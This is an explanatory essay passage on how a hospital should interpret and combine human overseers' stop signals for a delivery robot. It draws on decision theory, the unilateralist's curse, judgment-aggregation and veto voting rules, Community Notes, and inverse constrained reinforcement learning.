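Overseers share a standard if they agree on both what counts as harm and how much risk of harm justifies a stop. Dev disagrees with the others about what counts as harm. Ben agrees with them on that, but he may still disagree about how much risk justifies a stop. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, Ben's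 threshold for stopping may reflect how much worse he thinks an accident is than a delay.

### Deriving a threshold from two costs

Suppose that missing a danger costs M and a needless stop costs D, each measured against the right decision in the same situation. If the chance of danger is q, letting the robot continue has an expected cost of qM, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. The overseer should therefore stop the robot when

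q/(1 − q) > D/M, or equivalently q > D/(D + M)

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that a cut-off of this kind is the best rule. The overseer may or may not stop the robot, and the danger may or may not be real, which gives four possible outcomes. The losses from these outcomes affect the decision only through the ratio D/(D + M).

To turn this cut-off into the threshold τ of the three-trait model, we also need the prior odds of danger. In that model, dangerous situations average +1, safe ones average −1, and k is skill. An overseer who perceives a danger level of y should multiply the prior odds by exp(2k²y). At the threshold, the result should equal D/M, so

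τ = [ln(D/M) − ln(prior odds)] / (2k²)

With a 10% prior chance of danger, the prior odds are 1/9. Ada and Ben both have k = 1. Ada's threshold of 0 implies that she considers a missed danger 9 times as bad as a needless stop, so she presses when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. Ben's threshold of −1 implies that he considers a missed danger about 67 times as bad, so he presses when the chance exceeds about 1.5%.

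In 1,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous, the two would do as follows:

| Overseer | Missed dangers | Needless stops | Total cost at Ada's ratio of 9 | Total cost at Ben's ratio of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 16 | 143 | about 290 | about 1,200 |
| Ben | 2 | 450 | about 470 | about 600 |

Ada and Ben each do better than the other by their own weighting of missed dangers against needless stops. Compared with Ada, Ben makes 307 more needless stops and misses about 14 fewer dangers. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than about 23 times as bad as a needless stop should prefer Ben's threshold. A program that "corrects" Ben by moving his threshold to 0 replaces his ratio of 67 with her ratio of 9, and no fact about the robot shows that 9 is right.

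Calling all of Ben's needless stops false alarms is also misleading, because if he sees a 5% chance of danger, he will press while believing that the robot is probably safe. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that arguments like Rudner's confuse deciding how to act with deciding what to believe. Whether or not that objection holds for science, a stop is an action, so it needn't mean that the overseer believes there is danger.

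### What else could explain frequent stops

Ben's threshold could come from a mistaken belief about the facts rather than from unusual costs. With Ada's costs, he would have the same threshold if he believed that 45% of situations were dangerous instead of 10%. The hospital could correct that belief by showing him the real figure.

Low skill can also justify frequent stops. In the formula, if an overseer's weighting of the two errors puts the threshold below zero, lower skill moves it further down. Suppose two overseers both consider a missed danger 20 times as bad as a needless stop. The one with k = 1 should stop the robot in 27% of safe situations, and the one with k = 0.5 should stop it in 62%. Neither stops the robot more often than their shared standard warrants.

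Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found this effect among radiologists. They analysed 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined which radiologist read which X-ray. A diagnosis counted as missed if the patient came back with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it, whereas they would have missed less if they had differed only in caution. The model therefore let radiologists differ both in skill and in how they weighed a miss against an unnecessary diagnosis. It estimated that the average radiologist considered a miss 6.71 times as bad. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile and 7.91 at the 90th, a much narrower range than Ada's 9 to Ben's 67. Even these differences may not purely reflect values, because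 the model can't distinguish a radiologist with different values from one with a mistaken view of their own skill.

An overseer who stops an AI often isn't necessarily careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts to an AI were. The more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 can't be very inconsistent. Still, a program that treated high ratings as a sign of unreliability would have discounted many of the most consistent raters.

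To estimate how much worse Ben considers a missed danger than a needless stop, the hospital needs his decisions in uncertain cases. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of clear cases is enough, because people who weigh the two errors very differently all make the same choice in them. The planted stairwell that measures an overseer's vigilance is therefore useless for this purpose. If cases were spread evenly over all probabilities of danger, Laidlaw and Russell's bound implies that 369 decisions would locate a person's cut-off, the probability above which they stop, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For Ben, that would still leave a missed danger anywhere from about 40 to 200 times as bad as a needless stop, because small changes in a low cut-off imply large changes in this ratio.

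The result also assumes that the analyst knows how probable danger was given what Ben saw, and that Ben minimises his expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second assumption to cover people who ignore some of the evidence, but identifying their losses usually takes many more decisions if the analyst doesn't know what they ignore. An overseer also decides repeatedly whether to press now or keep watching. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses such decisions. It infers how much a person loses from errors by looking at when they stop gathering evidence, though it gives a set of possible values instead of one.

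### Who may set the costs

The hospital can reply that it doesn't matter how bad Ben thinks an accident would be, because that isn't his decision. The hospital answers for both accidents and delays, and it may know that a late blood sample can endanger a patient whom Ben never sees. It also has good reason to want the same rules whoever is on duty. Coyne argues for extension on similar grounds, saying that companies have a legitimate interest in how their systems behave and that it is clear who is responsible for any harm when designers keep control of the decisions.

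Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them, which supports separating the two jobs. The same evidence that a vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for inoculating monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have still not refuted Jeffrey's objection or Levi's.

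A hospital can adopt Jeffrey's division of labour without settling the philosophical question. The program uses the overseers' stops to estimate the chance of danger. A stop by Ada raises an estimate of 10% to 37%, and a stop by Ben raises it to 18%. How high the estimate must be before the program forbids the situation depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the hospital.

| How bad the hospital considers a missed danger | Cut-off for forbidding | Forbid after Ada's stop? | Forbid after Ben's stop? |
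|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as 1 needless stop | 50% | No | No |
| As bad as 4 needless stops | 20% | Yes | No |
| As bad as 20 needless stops | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |

As evidence, Ben's stops should therefore count for less than Ada's, and his silences for more. But correcting for his caution doesn't settle what to forbid. A program that adopts the most probable label uses the 50% cut-off in the first row, which treats an accident as no worse than a delay, and few hospitals would deliberately choose that ratio.

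The hospital could instead tell the overseers how it weighs missed dangers against unnecessary stops and ask them to adjust their thresholds. That may not work well, because people don't easily adapt their thresholds to stated payoffs (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). A single compulsory threshold could do harm if skill varies. When Chan and colleagues simulated one for their radiologists, unnecessary diagnoses fell but missed cases rose, and the overall result was worse than letting radiologists choose their own thresholds. Adjusting thresholds to each radiologist's skill helped slightly, and improving skill helped much more. For the robot, the hospital could keep the stop button for emergencies and ask overseers afterwards how likely they thought danger was. It could then apply its own weighting of the two errors to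 their answers.

The hospital's right to choose the ratio is limited, because patients bear much of the harm and had no say in the choice. The hospital should at least state the ratio openly and not describe the change as removing Ben's bias. Coyne warns that developers can seem to share responsibility with independent annotators while keeping control. A hospital would do the same if it advertised that four people could restrain its robot, then discounted every stop that its own ratio didn't justify.

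### A patient, a monitor and a safety engineer

Suppose the robot approaches an occupied bed and someone presses stop. The log entry would look the same whether that person was the patient, a hired monitor or the hospital's safety engineer, but the program should treat the three stops differently.

The patient has a claim to decide what comes close to their own bed. Coyne describes representative authority, which one patient lacks because they represent nobody else, but the paper also lists consent as a ground for authority. This claim doesn't depend on how well the patient judges danger, so the stop shouldn't be weighted by reliability. The resulting constraint should keep the robot away from this patient only, not from every bed. The hospital might still override the claim if the robot were bringing emergency equipment to the next bed.

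Giving a hired monitor a stop button doesn't give the monitor such a claim. The monitor's stop is evidence if the monitor saw a loose wheel, and delegated judgement, which the managers may overrule, if the monitor was applying the hospital's rule about distances. Dev is also a hired monitor, so the managers may decide that the robot can pass sleeping patients. But they would be overruling his values, so they shouldn't record his stops as errors. His stops would carry authority if patients had chosen him to represent them and the hospital had agreed to be bound by his stops.

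The safety engineer's stop is strong evidence because of the engineer's expertise, and the hospital may also have given the engineer the power to keep the robot out of service until the engineer is satisfied. Coyne notes that governments create independent agencies by delegating power like this. A manager's belief that the engineer is wrong isn't enough reason to restart the robot.

Evidence and authority often combine well. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because they tend to be right and because of how courts select jurors. Authority and extension don't combine, because a hospital can't promise the engineer independence and then replace anyone who disagrees with the managers. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because an overseer can't follow both the managers' opinion and the facts when the two differ.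 They don't conflict if the managers simply want overseers to find real hazards, and then the hospital should choose people who are good at that.

The same person can press stop for different reasons at different times. A patient who presses because there is water on the floor is giving evidence, but if they press because they don't want the robot nearby, they are exercising a right. This is another reason to log why each person pressed. The hospital should also check that a judgement is stable before turning it into a lasting constraint. One person in Ghafouri and colleagues' data gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100, then rated a differently worded version of the same request 0. A patient woken by the robot at night might feel differently the next afternoon, so the hospital should obey the stop at once and ask again later.

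Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. For the delivery robot, a stop on a slippery floor should be treated as evidence, while the hospital can extend its own judgement about how long a delivery may wait. A stop at the bedside should be treated as evidence about what patients mind, or as an exercise of authority if reasonable people still disagree and no fact settles the matter. These answers can conflict, as when one patient's refusal delays another's blood sample. Somebody must then decide which matters more, and Coyne notes that any of the three models could apply to that decision too.

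## Rules for combining what different overseers would forbid

Any overseer can halt the robot alone, so the hospital needs a rule for combining their judgements only when it decides what the robot may do on later runs. Suppose it shows recordings of disputed situations to each overseer separately, and each answers "forbid" or "allow" for every recording. The simplest rules count how many overseers gave each answer.

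### Counting objections

Suppose ten overseers each wrongly forbid 5% of safe situations and correctly forbid 60% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough to forbid a situation, a safe situation is allowed only when all ten overseers allow it, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This rule therefore forbids about 40% of safe situations.

| Objections needed | Safe situations forbidden | Dangerous situations allowed |
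|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.0003% | 37% |
| 10 (everyone) | almost none | 99.4% |

A majority vote allows 37% of dangerous situations, barely fewer than the 40% a single overseer would allow, because these overseers miss danger much more often than they see it where there is none. Forbidding a situation only when every overseer objects allows even more, since one inattentive person is enough to keep a dangerous route open. Unanimity is useful mainly for drawing up a short list of prohibitions that nobody will contest.

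The best quota depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to prohibit something needlessly. If one situation in ten is dangerous, a single objection should be enough only when a missed danger is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a needless prohibition. Two objections are best for ratios between about 63 and 1,800, and three for ratios between about 2 and 63. The best quota is therefore three for Ada, whose ratio is 9, and two for Ben, whose ratio of 67 is just above the cutoff.

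These figures depend heavily on the overseers making mistakes independently. If the ten overseers were five pairs who always gave the same answer, each mistake by a pair would produce two objections. A quota of two would then forbid 23% of safe situations instead of 8.6%.

Differences in values cause another problem for the one-objection rule. A second viewing may correct a false alarm, but it won't change Dev's mind about beds. Each new overseer with a firm conviction adds prohibitions that the others consider pointless, and eventually the robot may not be allowed to go anywhere.

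### The unilateralist's curse

The 40% figure is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of several people can carry out a plan alone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each sees the plan's true value plus an independent random error. The plan goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

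The same happens in reverse when anyone can block a plan, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. Ada's false-alarm rate is also 16%, so four overseers like her, each with a veto, would forbid half of all safe situations. If forbidding a route requires every overseer to object, the least worried one decides, and dangerous routes stay open.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss three kinds of remedy. People can share their information and reasons before anyone acts, though they may still disagree. They can also adjust for the fact that their own opinion matters only when it is the most extreme. In one version of the model, this raises the estimated value above which a person should act from zero to 0.54 when two people could act, and to 1 when four could. Finally, they can leave the decision to the group or to one of its members. Even letting the tallest person decide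 removes the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the model, a majority vote does almost as well as someone who knew the plan's true value would.

The second remedy would be dangerous if an overseer used it while holding a live stop button. Overseers already tend to watch less carefully when others are watching too, and one who wonders whether they are the most nervous person on duty will press late. It is safer if overseers press whenever they see danger and the program allows for the curse later, by requiring several objections before it makes a prohibition permanent.

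A majority vote does well in the model because errors are equally likely in both directions. The ten overseers' errors are lopsided, so a lower quota suits them better. The model also assumes a shared aim, which Ben has but Dev does not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who are affected by a plan but have no power to carry it out may also deserve a vote. For the robot, these people would include the patients.

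Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection. Much progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries, and whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, might have stayed silent if they had deferred to their peers. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. Similarly, a hospital's staff may already hesitate to press stop, and requiring several objections would then make that bias worse.

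### Weighing who objects

A quota only counts objections, while the log-odds weights of a reliability model take account of who objected and who didn't. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo judge a situation that has a 10% prior chance of danger, and two of the three forbid it. With the error rates worked out earlier, the chance of danger is 39% if Cleo is the one who allows it, 18% if Ada does, and 12% if Ben does, because a situation that even Ben allows is probably safe.

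Weighting by reliability is therefore the best rule for physical dangers on which the hospital has tested its overseers, but a poor one for disagreements over values, such as Dev's dispute about beds. When the hospital has three new overseers and little data about them, a quota may work just as well.

### Three routes and no way through

All the rules so far are applied to one situation at a time, which can go wrong when prohibitions depend on one another. Suppose the robot can reach the laboratory through the lobby, past the wards or through the basement. Ada, Ben and Dev agree that it needs a route, but each would allow a different one.

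| | Forbid the lobby? | Forbid the wards? | Forbid the basement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority voting forbids every route and leaves the robot stranded, even though each overseer would allow at least one route. Better judgement from the overseers might not help, since each overseer's view is already consistent.

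List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace this puzzle to the courts. A defendant is liable if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. One judge may think the contract was valid but unbroken, another that it was broken but invalid, and a third that it was both valid and broken. Most of the judges then accept each premise, but most reject the conclusion that the defendant is liable. Similarly, a majority of the overseers would forbid the lobby and a majority would forbid the wards, but only Dev would forbid both. Forbidding both would send the robot through the basement.

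List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge two independent claims, a third claim that both are true, and the denial of that third claim. Each member answers every question, avoids contradictions and accepts whatever follows from their answers. No method of combining their judgements can meet all the conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | What a hospital could do instead |
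|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every combination of consistent individual views | Rely on overseers whose views line up along one dimension |
| Anonymity | Everyone's judgement counts equally | Let the safety engineer decide when the votes conflict |
| Systematicity | The result on each question depends only on the votes on that question, in the same way for all questions | Vote on some questions and derive the answers to the rest |
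| Rational result | The group's judgements settle every question, don't conflict and include whatever follows from them | Leave some questions undecided |

A rule can give up universal domain without loss if overseers differ only in caution. They can then be lined up from least to most cautious, with those who would forbid something all at one end on every question. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that this kind of ordering avoids the paradox. With an odd number of overseers, the majority agrees on every question with the overseer in the middle, whose views are consistent. The overseers in the three-route case can't be lined up this way, because each disagrees with all the others about one route and would have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends.

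Giving up systematicity means voting on some questions first, and whoever chooses those questions determines the robot's route. If the hospital votes on the lobby and the wards, the majority forbids both, and the robot must use the basement, even though two of the three overseers would forbid that too. If the hospital votes on the lobby and the basement instead, the robot must go past the wards.

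The hospital could leave questions undecided by accepting only answers with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of questions. There are four questions, one for each route and one about whether the robot needs a route at all. Fewer than a quarter of the voters oppose each accepted answer, so at least one person agrees with every accepted answer, and the answers can't conflict. But with three overseers, an answer needs all three votes to be accepted. The overseers don't all agree about any route, so the hospital still has to decide whether the robot may use an undecided route.

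### Voting on each prohibition separately

Many prohibitions don't depend on one another in this way. Banning the robot from stairwells doesn't change the case for a speed limit near children. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied choices of this kind, in which voters can pick any subset of a list of objects. Here the objects are possible prohibitions, and the chosen subset is the constraint set.

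In *voting by committees*, each object has its own list of winning groups, and the voters choose the object if everyone in one of those groups supports it, however the others vote. The hospital could let any one overseer ban stairwells, require three votes for a speed limit, and require support from a patients' representative and one overseer for a rule about beds. A simple quota is the special case in which any group of at least a certain size wins.

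The theorem assumes that preferences are *separable*, which means that adding a prohibition an overseer favours always improves the set in their eyes, whatever else it contains. Under this assumption, voting by committees is the only kind of rule that lets every set of prohibitions result from some combination of votes and never lets anyone get a result they prefer by voting insincerely. It suits a constraint set because the hospital can use a strict rule for one danger and a lenient rule for another without giving anyone a reason to misreport their preferences.

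The result changes if some sets are impossible, such as the one that closes every route. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, give an example that carries over to two routes, the lobby and the wards, of which the hospital can close at most one. Suppose a closure requires all three overseers' votes. Two of them want to close only the wards. The third would like to close both but, since that is impossible, prefers closing the lobby to closing the wards, and closing either to closing neither. If this overseer votes sincerely, the wards get two votes and the lobby one, so both stay open. If the overseer votes to close the wards instead, they close, which the overseer prefers to leaving both open.

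The problem is worse when three routes can't all be closed but the other seven combinations are possible. If the rule must be able to produce each of those seven and must never reward insincere voting, Barberà, Massó and Neme's theorem shows that one overseer must decide everything. This holds even if each overseer judges a combination by adding up the values they place on its closures.

The hospital can avoid this by giving up some of the seven combinations. For example, it could improve the lighting in the basement and declare that route permanently open. The overseers could then vote on the lobby and the wards separately, because the basement would stay open whatever they decided.

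### Sharing out vetoes

A hospital that can't keep one route permanently open could instead limit how many routes the overseers can veto. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group of voters a number of vetoes in proportion to its size. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) puts it, a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates. If there are n voters and m options, a group of k voters can veto

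⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an option if it has enough vetoes to remove everything except options that all its members prefer to that one. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates how the proportional veto protects minorities. Suppose 60 people rank three options, from best to worst, as a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority vote picks a, which the other 40 rank last. Under the proportional veto, the 40 have ⌈3 × 0.4⌉ − 1 = 1 veto and can strike out a. The 60 also have one and can strike out c, which leaves b.

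With three routes and three overseers, one overseer alone can veto nothing, two together can veto one route, and all three together can veto two. The method needs rankings, so suppose that the overseers rank the routes as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Wards | Lobby | Basement |
| Ben | Lobby | Wards | Basement |
| Dev | Basement | Lobby | Wards |

Ada and Ben both rank the basement last, so together they veto it. No group can block either of the other routes. The hospital might then choose the lobby, which nobody ranks last.

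The proportional veto often leaves several options. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations of three voters with random preferences over three options, an average of 69% of the options remained. The rule also protects a minority only if it is large enough. With three options, a group needs more than a third of the voters to veto one, so a single patient among a hundred has no veto, however bad the outcome would be for them. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of related rules with an adjustable balance between majority power and minority protection.

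Moulin's rule chooses one option, but a hospital may have to adopt a whole set of operating rules. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) extend Moulin's rule to such choices in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*. They give the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising its doctoral students. Everyone has to follow all ten, so no group should have to accept more than its share of guidelines that it strongly opposes, even if it also gets some that it likes.

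Suppose a hospital opens two of five routes, and more than half the overseers rank routes A and B above C and D. Those overseers have enough vetoes to remove the fifth route and either C or D, so the hospital is not allowed to open both C and D. Aziz and colleagues prove that a set meeting their standard always exists, and describe ways to find one. Checking whether a given set meets the standard can take impractically long with many voters and options.

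### Protecting the worst-off group

The proportional veto depends on how many people object, but a hospital may care more about how badly a decision affects someone. Aziz and colleagues mention *least-misery* strategies, which designers of group recommendation systems use to avoid suggestions that one member would hate. For the robot, this means choosing the policy under which the worst-off group bears the smallest burden.

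Suppose a close pass causes each of 10 sleeping patients 6 points of distress, while a detour causes each of 90 other patients 1 point of inconvenience. The close pass causes less total harm, 60 points against 90. But the worst-off person loses 6 points under the close pass and only 1 under the detour, so the detour is better under a rule that protects the worst-off.

This rule suits harms that fall on a few people who can't avoid them. It needs a common scale for different people's burdens, which is hard to justify. It is also very sensitive to extreme reports. If one of the 90 claimed that the detour would cost them 7 points, the rule would switch back to the close pass. Averaging within groups reduces this sensitivity, but then somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. The rules that majority voting erased in Oesterling and colleagues' data could help identify groups whose objections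 deserve separate attention.

### Choosing a jury

Every rule gives more influence to whoever happens to be well represented among the overseers. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer choose that representation explicitly by specifying the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. It repeatedly draws juries of the chosen composition from the annotators, predicts each juror's answer, and returns the verdict of the median jury. It also reports how many juries disagreed with that verdict.

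The makeup of a jury can decide the outcome. Suppose two thirds of patients and one sixth of staff would forbid passing close to beds. A jury of three patients and nine staff would cast an average of 3.5 votes out of 12 for a ban. With nine patients and three staff, the average would be 6.5, a majority. A hospital could vary the makeup by question, giving patients more seats for bedside cases than for wet floors.

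Gordon and colleagues used the online comments that Mishra and colleagues later analysed, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Their jury learning program's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given each person's demographic groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian ones (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

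In an experiment, 18 moderators of online communities each designed a 12-person jury for a hypothetical social media platform. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found in the original data. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

That shows how much the classifications depend on who provides the labels, but not that the new ones were better. The moderators chose juries for an imaginary platform, and the program predicted the jurors' votes, so the jurors themselves never reviewed the verdicts. It would also be harder to predict the votes of a robot's overseers, because every annotator in the comment data had rated at least 20 comments, while a patient may press stop once in a hospital stay. Because each jury decides by majority vote or average, it can still close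 all three routes.

### Requiring support across viewpoints

A prohibition may be popular only because one camp is large. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a method that discounts that kind of popularity. Twitter's Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

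rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's leniency, and f_u × f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's score is i_n, the support left after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. Twitter showed notes with a score of at least 0.40.

For the robot, a rating of 1 could mean "forbid" and 0 "allow". Then i_u would capture Ben's readiness to forbid things, and f_u would capture Dev's view about beds. Suppose that μ is 0.3, that i_u is 0 for everyone, and that overseers fall into two camps, with f_u = +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Both camps forbid wet floors, so a wet floor has f_n = 0 and a score of 0.7, because 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. Only the first camp forbids close passes by beds, so a close pass has f_n = 0.5 and a score of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2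 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. With the 0.40 threshold, the hospital would forbid the wet floor but not the close pass.

The result would be the same if nine tenths of the overseers belonged to the first camp, as long as the other terms stayed fixed. To get this effect from real ratings, Wojcik and colleagues penalise large values of i_n, i_u and μ five times as heavily as large values of f. The program therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before it gives a note a high score.

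The researchers compared this method with an earlier rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The 41% figure may be too high, because the researchers used this survey to choose between methods. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%, but the researchers didn't test the 84% rule in that survey.

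Twitter designed the method to avoid showing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones. Applied to prohibitions, it avoids needless bans but leaves some dangers open. A harm that only one camp recognises will never lead to a prohibition, so Dev would always lose. If the possible harm is severe, the hospital could reverse the default and require support from both camps before it *allows* something. The method also needs far more than four people. Wojcik and colleagues had 3,261 raters even after they removed those with fewer than ten ratings.

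### Overseers who know the rule

People who know how the hospital combines their judgements may misreport them to get what they want. Suppose the program averages danger scores from 0 to 10 and forbids anything above 5. For a close pass, Dev's honest score is 6 and the other three each give 4, for an average of 4.5. If Dev reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.5 and the program forbids the pass. The median would prevent this, because it is 4 either way.

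Overseers can manipulate other rules in different ways. If the program counts stops instead of people, an overseer who dislikes the noise outside their office can get that corridor closed by pressing stop there every day. Under reliability weighting, someone can gain influence by agreeing with colleagues on easy cases, then use it on the one prohibition they care about. Under the proportional veto, voters may benefit from misstating their rankings.

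Community Notes has a similar weakness. To keep out bad raters, it drops those whose early ratings match the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that bad raters can get past this filter and reduce the number of notes published for the group they target. Such attacks are easier when ordinary raters are biased for or against one side. The paper suggests looking for raters who undervalue published notes, and checking the notes' leanings with a method outside the system.

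If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences at all, every voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards insincere votes. A hospital can still make manipulation harder by counting each person once per situation, hiding colleagues' answers until everyone has voted, and holding separate votes on prohibitions that don't depend on one another. To discourage copying, Wojcik and colleagues similarly judged raters only on ratings they made before a note had a verdict.

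The hospital should keep the live stop button separate from decisions about permanent bans as far as possible. If every stop adds weight to a permanent ban, an overseer who wants a corridor to stay open to the robot may hesitate to stop it there. The hospital should promise that a stop will lead only to a review, and then hold a separate vote on the recording.

### Irreversible harm and costly delay

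Voting by committees lets the hospital set a different quota for each prohibition. The hospital can use the other rules where prohibitions interact or where the burden falls unevenly.

| What is at stake | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible injury, with an easy alternative | One objection imposes a temporary ban | The robot loses many safe routes |
| Injury and delay both matter | Two or three objections, or reliability weights | Overseers share a blind spot |
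| Mainly delay or inconvenience | A majority, or support across viewpoints | A minority's harm goes unrecognised |
| A burden on a few people who can't avoid it | Protection of the worst-off, or a jury with seats for them | Somebody has to choose the groups |
| Several routes, one of which must stay open | One route always open, or a proportional veto | A small group has no veto |

The case for acting on one objection is strongest when the harm would be permanent and the ban could be lifted. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action. A hospital can reopen a corridor next week, but it can't undo a fall down the stairs. Even so, by the figures for ten overseers, a single objection justifies a lasting ban only if the accident is about 1,800 times as bad as the detour. If one situation in a hundred is dangerous instead of one in ten,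 the ratio rises to about 20,000. A fall down the stairs may be that much worse than a detour, but a scuffed wall is not.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when the robot is carrying blood for an emergency operation. Wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing are then both dangerous, and a rule that always favours stopping will sometimes lead to a death. The hospital should decide such cases in advance, using its best estimate of both risks, and have a person ready to carry the blood if the robot stops.

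A temporary ban needs an end date, because a robot that avoids a corridor produces no evidence that the corridor is safe. When the ban is due to expire, the hospital could send the robot through slowly with someone walking beside it, then show the recordings to the overseers and ask them to vote again.

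## One shared constraint set or several, and how an agent behaves under them

Every voting rule produces one list of prohibitions for everybody. The hospital could instead keep a separate constraint set for each group, or forbid only what all the groups avoid and treat the rest as individual preferences. Researchers have built programs that learn both arrangements, though from demonstrations rather than stop signals. These programs use *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, which infers what an expert considers forbidden by finding actions that would be rewarding but that the expert never takes. If a porter always walks around the isolation ward even though cutting through it would save a minute, the program infers that the ward is out of bounds.

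With several experts, the program has to work out what they have in common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes experts who have different goals but obey the same constraints from experts who obey different constraints.

### A separate constraint set for each group

Trucks need to keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front than cars do, so a single rule fitted to both would suit neither. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, start from a pile of runs that nobody has labelled by type of expert. Their program repeats three steps:

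1. Sort the runs. The program estimates how often each type of expert visits each state and takes each action there, then assigns each run to the type that makes the whole run most probable.
2. Infer each type's constraints. A neural network estimates how permissible each action is for that type. Training raises the estimate for actions in the experts' runs and lowers it for actions that only the program's own agent takes.
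3. Train an agent to act like each type under those constraints, with a bonus for resembling its own type and not the others. The agents' runs then improve the estimates in step 1.

The first step uses whole runs because different experts often act alike at any given moment. If Ada and Dev drove the robot themselves, their runs would look the same in every corridor and differ only beside a bed.

On small grid maps with two or three types of expert, methods that fitted a single constraint function recovered only one type's constraints. The researchers also tested simulated robots with two types of expert, one barred from going too far backwards and the other from going too far forwards. The table shows how often the trained agents broke each type's constraints.

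| Simulated robot | One constraint function for both types | Separate constraint functions |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

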